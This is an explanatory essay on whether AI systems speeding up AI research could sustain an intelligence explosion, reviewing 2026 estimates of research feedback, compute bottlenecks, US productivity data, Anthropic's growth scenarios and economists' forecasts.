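AI companies use their current systems to help build the next ones, so economists can now measure parts of this feedback loop instead of assuming them. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues compiled the available figures and concluded that feedback within AI research was probably too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, but was getting stronger.

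### The 15% threshold

Their calculation follows an improvement in AI algorithms around a loop. More efficient algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems increase research effort, and more research effort improves the algorithms again. Progress can accelerate without any growth in staff or computing power if

returns to research × response of research effort to capabilities × response of capabilities to efficiency > 1

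The returns to research, r, are about 1 for AI algorithms. The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capabilities by putting results from many tests of AI systems on one scale. The response of capabilities to efficiency is 6.5, so making algorithms 1% more efficient adds 0.065 points to the index, and doubling their efficiency adds 4.5 points.

For the product to exceed 1, each additional point must therefore raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

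To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues started from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

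At 9%, the product is 0.56, so each 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further 0.56% improvement. Over successive rounds, this feedback would more than double the effect of any other improvement, but it could not keep progress accelerating. To reach the threshold, research would have had to become about 12 times as productive over the same 16 points.

All three numbers are uncertain. If algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year, r is 0.37 and the threshold rises to 42%. The highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite is tenfold a year. At that rate, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below their estimate of 9%.

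The figure of 6.5 comes from comparing models that companies trained with different amounts of computing power. It is based on the assumption that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power, but many past algorithmic improvements worked best in very large models. If companies stopped building larger models, further improvements of this kind might add less to capabilities. But researchers may have favoured such improvements because they expected models to keep growing. In that case, they could look for other kinds if the growth stopped.

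The response of research effort to capabilities is the least certain of the three. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. The estimate also covers only the work people do, and AI research needs a lot of computing power too. If staff account for a third of research costs and σ is 1, making them four times as productive raises research effort by only 59%, or 3% per point.

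However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 17%, which is above the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate the response. Older data suggest that one more point of capability is worth as much as running 15–30% more AI researchers. Multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes on running them gives the effect on total research effort. Even with the 30% figure, the effect would reach the threshold only if companies spent more than half of their research budgets on running AI researchers, and they don't publish this share.

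### Surveys and lines of code

In a 2026 survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, a much smaller gain than Anthropic's staff reported. The highest figure comes from counting code. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its products and systems.

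The table treats each figure as a gain in total research effort over the same 16 points, which is generous to all of them.

| Measure | Gain | Gain per point | Further improvement from each 1% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR survey, low end | 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14% |
| METR survey, high end | 2 times | 4% | 0.28% |
| Anthropic staff survey | 4 times | 9% | 0.56% |
| Code per Anthropic engineer | 8 times | 13% | 0.84% |
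| Needed for self-sustaining acceleration | 12 times | 15% | 1% |

Even the amount of code falls short of the threshold, and it is a poor measure of new ideas. When code is easier to write, engineers write more of it for less important purposes, and AI may use more lines than a person would for the same job. Faster coding also doesn't speed up the rest of the work. If writing code takes half of an engineer's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, each project takes 56% as long as before, so the engineer completes only 1.8 times as many.

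Surveys can cover all of a person's work, but people may judge their own productivity badly. The measured effect of AI on experienced programmers in 2025 was negative, which is a reason to treat survey answers with caution.

Tests of specific research skills avoid some of these problems. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. In other company tests, AI systems generally beat people who had 8–40 hours to optimise a program, but they often failed at complex debugging.

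### How well AI chooses experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the most detailed test of research judgement so far, separates choosing experiments from writing code. It gave AI systems eight research problems, such as selecting training data for a language model. The system being tested described each experiment and interpreted the result, while another AI system, the same in every attempt, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing time on one Nvidia H100 chip.

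Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work on the same problems with the same coding system, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models they tested, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as these attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

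The leading models are becoming more efficient, reaching an expert's result with less computing time. Since December 2025, this efficiency has doubled every three months, compared with every 14 months before. But their final scores relative to the experts' scores have doubled about every 15 months both before and after that date. The efficiency figures alone would therefore exaggerate how much research progress has accelerated.

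Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' submissions for originality. Most of the stronger ones combined published methods, and none contained a component that was new to the research literature. The human experts did not invent anything either. They combined existing methods in 72% of their submissions, adjusted the settings of a known method in 20%, and modified a method in 8%. This result doesn't show that people are more original, because the problems may not have required inventions.

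The problems were also unusually easy to check. A program scored each solution, while in real research it is often unclear what counts as progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four problems, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts. The experts had the scoring rule, so the 0.54 figure understates how Opus would compare under equal conditions. With only four problems, the fall is also not statistically significant.

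Anthropic built a separate test, TASTE, to measure whether AI can choose which problems are worth solving, a skill TasteVal does not test. TASTE uses 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time, so even a good test of this skill can give only a rough measure.

Jaffe and Sherburn's results can strengthen the feedback in Cunningham and colleagues' model. Since December 2025, efficiency at choosing experiments has doubled for every 4.6 points on the capabilities index, so each additional point has the same effect as about 15% more computing power for experiments. If AI ran an entire laboratory and no research money went to people, the feedback could sustain itself across most of the plausible range of values.

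This depends on nearly complete automation. Suppose a third of research spending still goes to people, half to experiments and a sixth to running AI researchers, and that one more point has the same effect as 25% more AI researchers. Research effort then rises by about 12% per point, which is below the threshold. The calculation also assumes that gains on small problems with a single chip also apply to the largest models.

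### Whether experiments need more computing power

AI researchers who choose better experiments can learn more from the same chips. But if some experiments are unavoidable, a fixed supply of chips will eventually limit progress, however good the researchers are. The outcome depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies combined the two as chips became cheaper relative to wages.

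In the first model, computing power and researchers combine directly to produce research effort. As the relative price of computing power fell, companies bought much more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is 2.6, so researchers can easily make up for a shortage of chips.

The second model instead counts experiments, each nearly as large as a leading model's training run. Leading models grew so quickly that a typical experiment became more expensive even though computing power became cheaper. The estimate of σ in this model is about zero, which means that adding researchers contributes almost nothing unless they can run more experiments.

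The two results have opposite implications for AI that can replace all human researchers. If σ is above 1, such AI could sustain an acceleration with a fixed supply of chips, as long as r is also above 1. If σ is below 1, progress could keep accelerating only if β were negative, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data are too weak to choose between the models. They consist of 27 annual observations from four companies, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for how much computing power most of these companies used for research, so they assumed it was always one third of the amount used for training. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, which is a serious problem for the second model. The first estimate is not secure either, as it falls to 1.5 with only the data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.9 with a different calculation of computing prices.

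Much depends on whether researchers can learn what works in large models from small experiments. If an experiment a thousandth the size were just as informative, a company could run a thousand times as many with the same computing power. But this would be a one-off gain. To keep relieving the bottleneck as models grow, AI would have to get steadily better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

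### From current trends to an intelligence explosion

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much AI has contributed to research so far. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, estimates whether feedback would become self-sustaining if recent trends continued. In its model, self-sustaining feedback requires AI to keep taking over new research tasks, because otherwise the tasks left to people would hold back research. AI must also keep needing less computing power for each task, or companies would have to spread the same number of chips over more work.

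The paper estimates the speed of automation from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Based on the lengths of METR's test tasks, each doubling would let AI take over about 60% of the research work that people still do. The paper attributes just under half of the growth in the time horizon to better software, and counts only this part because its model holds computing power fixed.

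By these estimates, the return to research is 3.45 for automation and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating. Both exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations that allowed for errors in the data, though the paper warns against reading this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations, and uncertainty about how fast it improves mattered more than all other uncertainties combined.

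The central estimate for efficiency is probably too high, because it uses staff alone to measure the growth of research effort. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI includes computing power and implies that research effort grew at a continuous rate of 1.15 a year, instead of 0.86. With that figure, the return for efficiency falls to 0.80, below the threshold. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments as a possible bottleneck.

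Ord argued in August 2026 that measurements like these cannot confirm or rule out an intelligence explosion, because the feedback loop may later rise above or fall below the strength needed for one. Even if AI capabilities grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, they would never become infinite in finite time.

Ord considers it plausible that progress would speed up while AI shortens the time it takes to build each new generation of AI, then settle at a high but constant growth rate once that time could not fall further. If each generation were 50% more efficient than the last, and the time between generations fell from a year to a minimum of three months, efficiency would grow by 50% a year at first and eventually by about 400% a year. Ord therefore suggests that AI companies report how long each generation takes, which would help show whether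 an acceleration could continue.

METR's time horizon would become infinite if AI systems stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test, even if they still lacked creativity or learned slowly from new experience. This is a problem for forecasts of research automation that rely on the time horizon, including the one in *Efficiency vs Capability*.

### New ideas and thin papers in other sciences

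Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that AI can produce new ideas. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In December, Anthropic published a counterexample by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras describes. The lack of inventions in TasteVal therefore doesn't show that AI is generally unable to invent.

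The number of papers is a much less reliable sign of progress. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), the preprint server arXiv reported that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to more than 40,000. Its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope", and arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Measured by paper counts, research output would appear to have doubled, though many of the additional papers contained little that was new.

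*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes a study by Hao and colleagues of natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not, but the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%. Productive scientists may be more likely to adopt AI, so the difference in output does not measure AI's effect. The narrowing could mean that scientists increasingly duplicate one another's work, which would lower λ.

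AI can also direct scientists towards neglected subjects. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. According to Bazzichi and colleagues, Hill and Stein found that basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown increased relative to research on proteins with a known structure. This is better evidence than a count of all papers, because it compares proteins for which AI provided new information with proteins for which it provided much less. But more research on a protein may not lead to a useful treatment.

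In drug research, AI has sped up discovery most for drugs of medium novelty, and in companies with enough expertise to recognise its false leads. In materials science, generative AI has solved some problems but has struggled with complicated questions that require specialist knowledge. Some of the studies behind these findings predate the current generation of AI, so they may understate what it can do. They still suggest that human expertise and AI worked best together, as one would expect if both are essential.

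Faster discovery also shortens only part of the path to a new product. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to reach patients, including three for discovery. If AI made discovery instantaneous, the drug would still take nine years. AI could help more by finding better drugs, so that fewer fail in clinical trials, but it takes years of trials to find out whether it has.

Competition could lead companies to pursue less ambitious research. In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, AI makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields, which at first encourages companies to attempt more radical inventions. But as AI takes over more research tasks, competitors replace each invention sooner, so its profits don't last as long. Beyond a certain point, companies may prefer smaller and safer improvements. Knowledge can still grow faster because these improvements come more often, but its growth can slow if they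 become small enough.

### Why progress in code and mathematics may not spread

A computer can check a program or a formal proof quickly, so AI systems can make millions of attempts and learn from those that succeed. Ord notes that progress may level off in work without such checks, even with unlimited computing power. A doctor may wait months to learn whether a treatment worked, and a manager may never learn whether another decision would have been better.

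Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only narrow capabilities need to feed back into AI research, so the feedback loop could become self-sustaining while AI was still poor at much of the work in the rest of the economy.

Suppose that, through the narrow loop, each 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency makes efficiency grow 0.2% faster, but also reduces the effect of further efficiency gains on broad capabilities by 0.3%. AI research then accelerates, while the broad capabilities that matter for most of the economy grow about 0.1% more slowly.

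The acceleration could also stall within AI research. Some improvements to training, such as making a program run faster on a given chip, are much easier to make and check than others. But if a program already uses half the chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed. Once AI had exhausted such improvements, progress would depend on harder problems, such as finding a better basic design for AI models.

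Even very large gains in easily checked work would directly affect only a small part of the economy. If σ is 0.5, free and unlimited software would raise American GDP by about 2%, and pure mathematics is a far smaller field than software. Larger gains would have to come from using new programs and theorems to improve other work, such as designing materials or running factories. People would then have to test the designs and build the equipment.

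Progress could spread faster if narrow AI research produced a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples. Cunningham and colleagues consider this possible because a system might find such an algorithm while improving its test results. AI could then learn tasks in which each attempt is slow or expensive, including many in medicine, construction and management.

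## What GDP data show and what economists forecast

A discovery can raise GDP only after companies turn it into something they can use or sell. AI has sped up discovery in several fields, but as of autumn 2026 its effect on American productivity was too small to separate from other causes. Forecasts for 2030 range from hardly any extra growth to 15% a year, mainly because economists disagree about how much work AI will do by then.

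### From a new idea to GDP

Engineers turn an idea into a design and test it. Companies then invest in plants and equipment, customers adopt the product, and businesses reorganise their work around it. Productivity rises only once the same workers and machines produce more or better output.

AI mainly shortens the steps done on a computer. Oettl explains in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (2026) that AI can take software through almost every stage from idea to test thousands of times entirely on a computer, while drugs and computer chips need physical tests. AI can also help plan a factory, but people still have to build it.

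Companies have adopted AI quickly, but few have reorganised around it. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed American executives and found that adoption was widespread but shallow. The measured productivity gains were smaller than the gains the executives perceived. Reorganising can lower productivity at first, because a company pays people to change its procedures before the changes increase its output.

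Such delays postpone an acceleration but do not necessarily make it smaller. If a typical invention takes ten years to reach the market, a doubling of the rate of invention in 2026 will appear in GDP around 2036. Today's GDP figures are therefore weak evidence about the research AI has done since 2025.

Some benefits never appear in GDP. If someone who used to pay $300 for a contract now writes it with a free chatbot, GDP falls by that amount, at least until that person spends the money on something else. A drug that gives patients ten more healthy years may cost no more than the one it replaces. GDP can also rise before research produces any benefit, because statisticians count research spending as investment. A failed project adds as much to GDP in the year the money is spent as a successful one with the same budget.

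### American productivity in 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives these growth rates for output per hour in American business outside farming:

| Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1947–2026 | 2.2% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% |
| 2019–2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026, annualised | 4.9% |

Productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the slow decade before, but only about as fast as its average since 1947. The last figure, an annualised 4.9%, is the highest since 2020, but quarterly rates are unreliable. A month earlier, the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reported a first estimate of 3.6% for the same quarter. An annualised rate assumes the quarter's pace lasts a whole year, so raising the estimated level of productivity by 0.3% increased the rate from 3.6% to 4.9%.

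Other rich countries had no comparable pickup up to 2024, when the latest OECD figures end.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has had only a small effect on total productivity so far. They attribute the recent pickup to causes already at work before generative AI spread. They finished most of their analysis in June, but newer figures give little reason to revise it, since growth over the past year was almost the same as the average since 2019. They do expect large and lasting effects eventually, because AI is spreading widely, improving quickly and leading to further inventions.

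Industry data also suggest that AI explains little of the pickup in productivity growth. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that a few industries accounted for most of it. Productivity tended to grow faster in industries that used more AI, but this explained little of the change in overall productivity growth.

Imas is more optimistic. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, he wrote in March 2026 that a large upward revision to the official data showed signs of gains from AI, which he had expected to appear soon. But a revision to the total does not show what caused the growth, and Federal Reserve staff reached the opposite conclusion three months later.

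### Growth from building data centres

AI has had a much clearer effect on investment. Carollo and colleagues report that spending on data centres has risen sharply. Part of this spending pays for higher prices, especially for memory chips, and adds nothing to real GDP.

Spending on a data centre adds to GDP while companies are building it, whether or not it later proves useful. Spending on imported equipment adds nothing, because statisticians subtract imports. If a company spends $1 billion on a data centre, including $600 million on imported chips, GDP rises by $400 million.

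Data-centre construction raises growth only while spending on it keeps rising. If investment in data centres goes from 1% to 2% of GDP in a year and all of it is domestic, it adds about one percentage point to that year's growth. If it then stays at 2%, it adds nothing to growth, and if it falls back to 1%, it subtracts about a point.

Once a data centre is running, it raises output per hour by giving workers more capital, an effect that TFP growth leaves out. The quarterly figures for 2026 cover only output per hour, so they cannot show how much of the latest growth came from better technology.

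### Three forecasts from one formula

Acemoglu and, separately, Aghion and Bunel forecast AI's effect on TFP in 2024. They used the same formula:

TFP gain = share of tasks AI could do × share of those worth automating × cost saving × labour's share

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use a similar formula for three scenarios. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the inputs:

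| Input or result | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Modest scenario | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could do | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those that AI takes on | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Total TFP gain | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
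| Period | 10 years | 10 years | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |
| Gain per year (percentage points) | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

The scenarios measure cost savings in logarithms, so a saving of 0.80 means the cost of a task falls by 55%. Their TFP gains come from the full model and differ slightly from the product of the inputs.

Aghion and Bunel's forecast is ten times Acemoglu's because it multiplies three inputs that are each higher than his. They assume that AI could do three times as many tasks, that 2.2 times as large a share of those tasks would be worth automating, and that automating each one would save 1.5 times as much. In effect, AI takes over 30% of tasks within ten years in their forecast, compared with less than 5% in Acemoglu's.

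Both forecasts predate AI systems that can work for hours without help, and neither includes automated research. The formula covers only the gain from doing existing tasks more cheaply, which is a level effect. Once AI does every task worth automating and costs stop falling, the extra growth ends.

### What separates the Anthropic scenarios

Korinek and colleagues start all three scenarios from the same estimates for mid-2026. They estimate that AI could help with 14% of the economy's tasks, measured by wages, and that people used it for about a tenth of that work, or 1.4% of the total. By 2030, AI does 4% of the work in the modest scenario, 12% in the substantial one and 30% in the extreme one. AI does 90% of its share without a human partner in the extreme scenario, compared with half in the modest one.

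| Result at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Stock of ideas, compared with no AI | +0.07% | +0.20% | +0.61% |

In the extreme scenario, higher TFP directly accounts for less than half of the extra GDP. Most of the rest comes from the larger capital stock, because companies invest heavily in machines that can replace workers. Higher unemployment offsets part of this gain.

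New ideas contribute almost nothing in any scenario because of how the model treats research. The economy spends a given share of GDP on research, so AI increases research effort only by making GDP larger. The idea production function has λ = 1 and β = 2.86, so r is 0.35. In the extreme scenario, GDP and research effort are both about a third higher by 2030. That would eventually raise the stock of ideas by 10%, but most of the gain would arrive after 2030.

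AI could increase research effort by much more than it increases GDP. If AI had doubled research effort in mid-2026, the same equation implies that the stock of ideas would be about 5% larger by 2030 than without AI. With a tenfold increase, it would be about 35% larger. These figures exclude the time needed to test and adopt the ideas, but they show that the contribution of research is small largely because of the assumption about research effort.

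The model also leaves out any effect of new ideas on AI itself. The assumed cost savings already include the results of AI improving itself, and Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the innovation effect "likely a lower bound". Korinek also worked with Davidson on the model in which growth can become explosive when AI does 13% of tasks. AI does more than twice that share in the extreme scenario of the cost-savings model, but that model has no feedback through research and uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 instead of 1.

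Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the scenarios, reports that more than one outside reviewer thought the model might underestimate AI's effect on technological progress. Some reviewers considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought AI's effects already exceeded those in the modest scenario.

The extreme scenario has since appeared in the press as a forecast. According to The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark cited the $44 trillion figure at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. That figure is GDP in the extreme scenario, and Korinek and colleagues do not assign that scenario a probability. In their model, GDP would reach about $33.5 trillion by 2030 even without AI.

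### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas expect AI to become far more capable, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They show that a textbook model can produce explosive growth if machines replace workers, then list five conditions that would all have to hold for this to happen in practice.

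First, automation must be fast and reach the whole economy. Second, people must keep spending heavily on what machines produce. If they spend their extra income on land, or on services they value because a person provides them, Baumol's cost disease will hold back growth.

Third, someone must buy the additional output, and firms must be willing to invest in producing it. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas illustrates the problem with a hypothetical island of 100 workers and 10 owners of capital. If machines replace the workers, the workers lose their wages, and firms that expect weak demand may cut investment until the economy shrinks.

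This could happen, but it doesn't have to, because the income that workers lose goes to owners of capital, who can spend or invest it. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, workers as a group earn about as much in 2030 as they would without AI, and income from capital is 81% higher. But the model assumes that demand is not weak, so it is not evidence that firms would keep investing.

The fourth condition is that AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of economic value. If growth would otherwise be 12%, an attack that lowered output by 5% would reduce that year's growth to about 6%.

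The fifth condition is that AI automates R&D and makes technology grow explosively. A single year of double-digit growth might not require this. Growth reaches 15% in the extreme scenario even though the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than without AI. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that an economy could grow by 30% a year just by building AI workers and machines. In both cases, AI must still become much better and cheaper, and Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. AI research could achieve that without any acceleration in medicine or manufacturing.

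Faster research in other fields matters more for growth after machines have taken over the tasks they can do, because growth in income per person then depends increasingly on better technology. With r = 0.32 and a labour share of 0.6, technology would have to be four times as advanced to make people ten times as rich as they would otherwise have been. That would take about 75 times as much research effort, and the full gain would take decades to arrive.

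AI companies might be able to supply 75 times as many researchers, but laboratories, test sites and clinical trials are harder to multiply. Even successful research must then go through construction and adoption, which are slower. The fifth condition is therefore plausible for software well before it is plausible for the whole economy, and 10–15 years is little time for the rest of the economy to catch up.

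### The case for growth of 10% or more

Several people at AI companies expect much faster growth than Moll and Imas do. Moll and Imas cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who says AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner writes in *Situational Awareness* that the coming decade "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which would mean 100% annual growth if output doubled every year.

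In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu argues that a sustained AI-driven acceleration in GDP growth would fit the long historical record, in which growth has sped up before. He adds that many countries have grown by more than 10% a year while catching up with richer ones.

Catch-up growth shows that an economy can build factories, train workers and change its institutions fast enough to grow at double-digit rates. But countries that are catching up can copy techniques already invented elsewhere, so their growth does not show that research can advance that quickly. It is better evidence that AI will raise growth by doing existing kinds of work than that it will do so through new inventions.

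Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that AI will create more value by automating work across the economy than by speeding up research. It contrasts this view with Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which three of the five main benefits of AI come from research. If Epoch AI is right, weak returns to research are less of an obstacle to growth, but growth depends more on how quickly AI takes over ordinary jobs, including physical ones. Growth from automation alone could also slow once few tasks are left to automate, unless the economy can keep adding machines without running short of other inputs.

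### A bet on growth of 15%

The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) concerns whether American GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, will grow by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. Moll and Andrew Ho have staked $240,000 against such growth, and William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen have staked $60,000 on it. At these odds, the bet favours MacAskill's side if the probability of such growth is above 20%.

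GDP per person in some quarter must be at least 15% above the highest level recorded up to a year earlier. Without this rule, a rebound from a recession could decide the bet, as might have happened after the pandemic. The population figure must also exclude AI systems, even if official statistics someday include them.

In Anthropic's extreme scenario, MacAskill's side would narrowly win the bet in 2030. The scenario's 15.4% growth rate is logarithmic, equivalent to an ordinary rate of about 16.6%, or slightly over 16% per person. Because the bet tests for one very fast year rather than a lasting acceleration, his side would win even if growth then returned to 2%, but would lose if growth held steady at 12% a year until 2033.

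### Surveys of experts and the public

Most people forecast much lower growth than the best-known optimists do. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey from early 2026, covers academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected GDP growth of 2.5% a year. Typical official and private forecasts were 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

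The median respondents also expected substantial AI progress by 2030, so their growth forecasts did not depend on that progress stopping. Even respondents at AI companies did not typically forecast double-digit growth. The survey came before the AI results in mathematics and cryptography later that year, which may have changed some opinions about research.

Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and entered the median answers into their model. According to Anthropic, the model projected GDP about 10% higher in 2030 than without AI, close to the substantial scenario. Respondents disagreed most sharply about research: 39% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030, while 40% thought it never would.

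### What a few years of data can show

Current data cannot show which of the Anthropic scenarios is closest to the truth. With inputs for mid-2026, the formula implies that AI had raised TFP by only 0.25–0.4% since 2024. The latest revision changed the estimated level of output per hour in a single quarter by about the same amount. GDP hardly differs between the three scenarios until mid-2026, and almost all of the divergence comes after 2027.

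A few more years of data may not show whether productivity growth has risen if the change is modest. Suppose productivity growth in a typical year is 1.5 percentage points above or below its average. The average over three years then has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so a true increase of one point could easily look like no change. After nine years the standard error is still 0.5 points.

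A jump in GDP growth to 15% would be obvious immediately, but it could still be temporary. In the extreme scenario, the share of the economy's work that AI does rises about 21-fold between mid-2026 and 2030, from 1.4% to 30%. The model caps this share at 62% because it excludes physical work, so the share can only about double after 2030. Robots could raise the cap, and further cost savings would add to growth for longer, but the spread of AI to new tasks could not keep growth at 15% permanently.

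To see whether productivity growth falls back towards its old rate or stays higher, economists would need data from after this spread slows and investment stops rising as a share of GDP.
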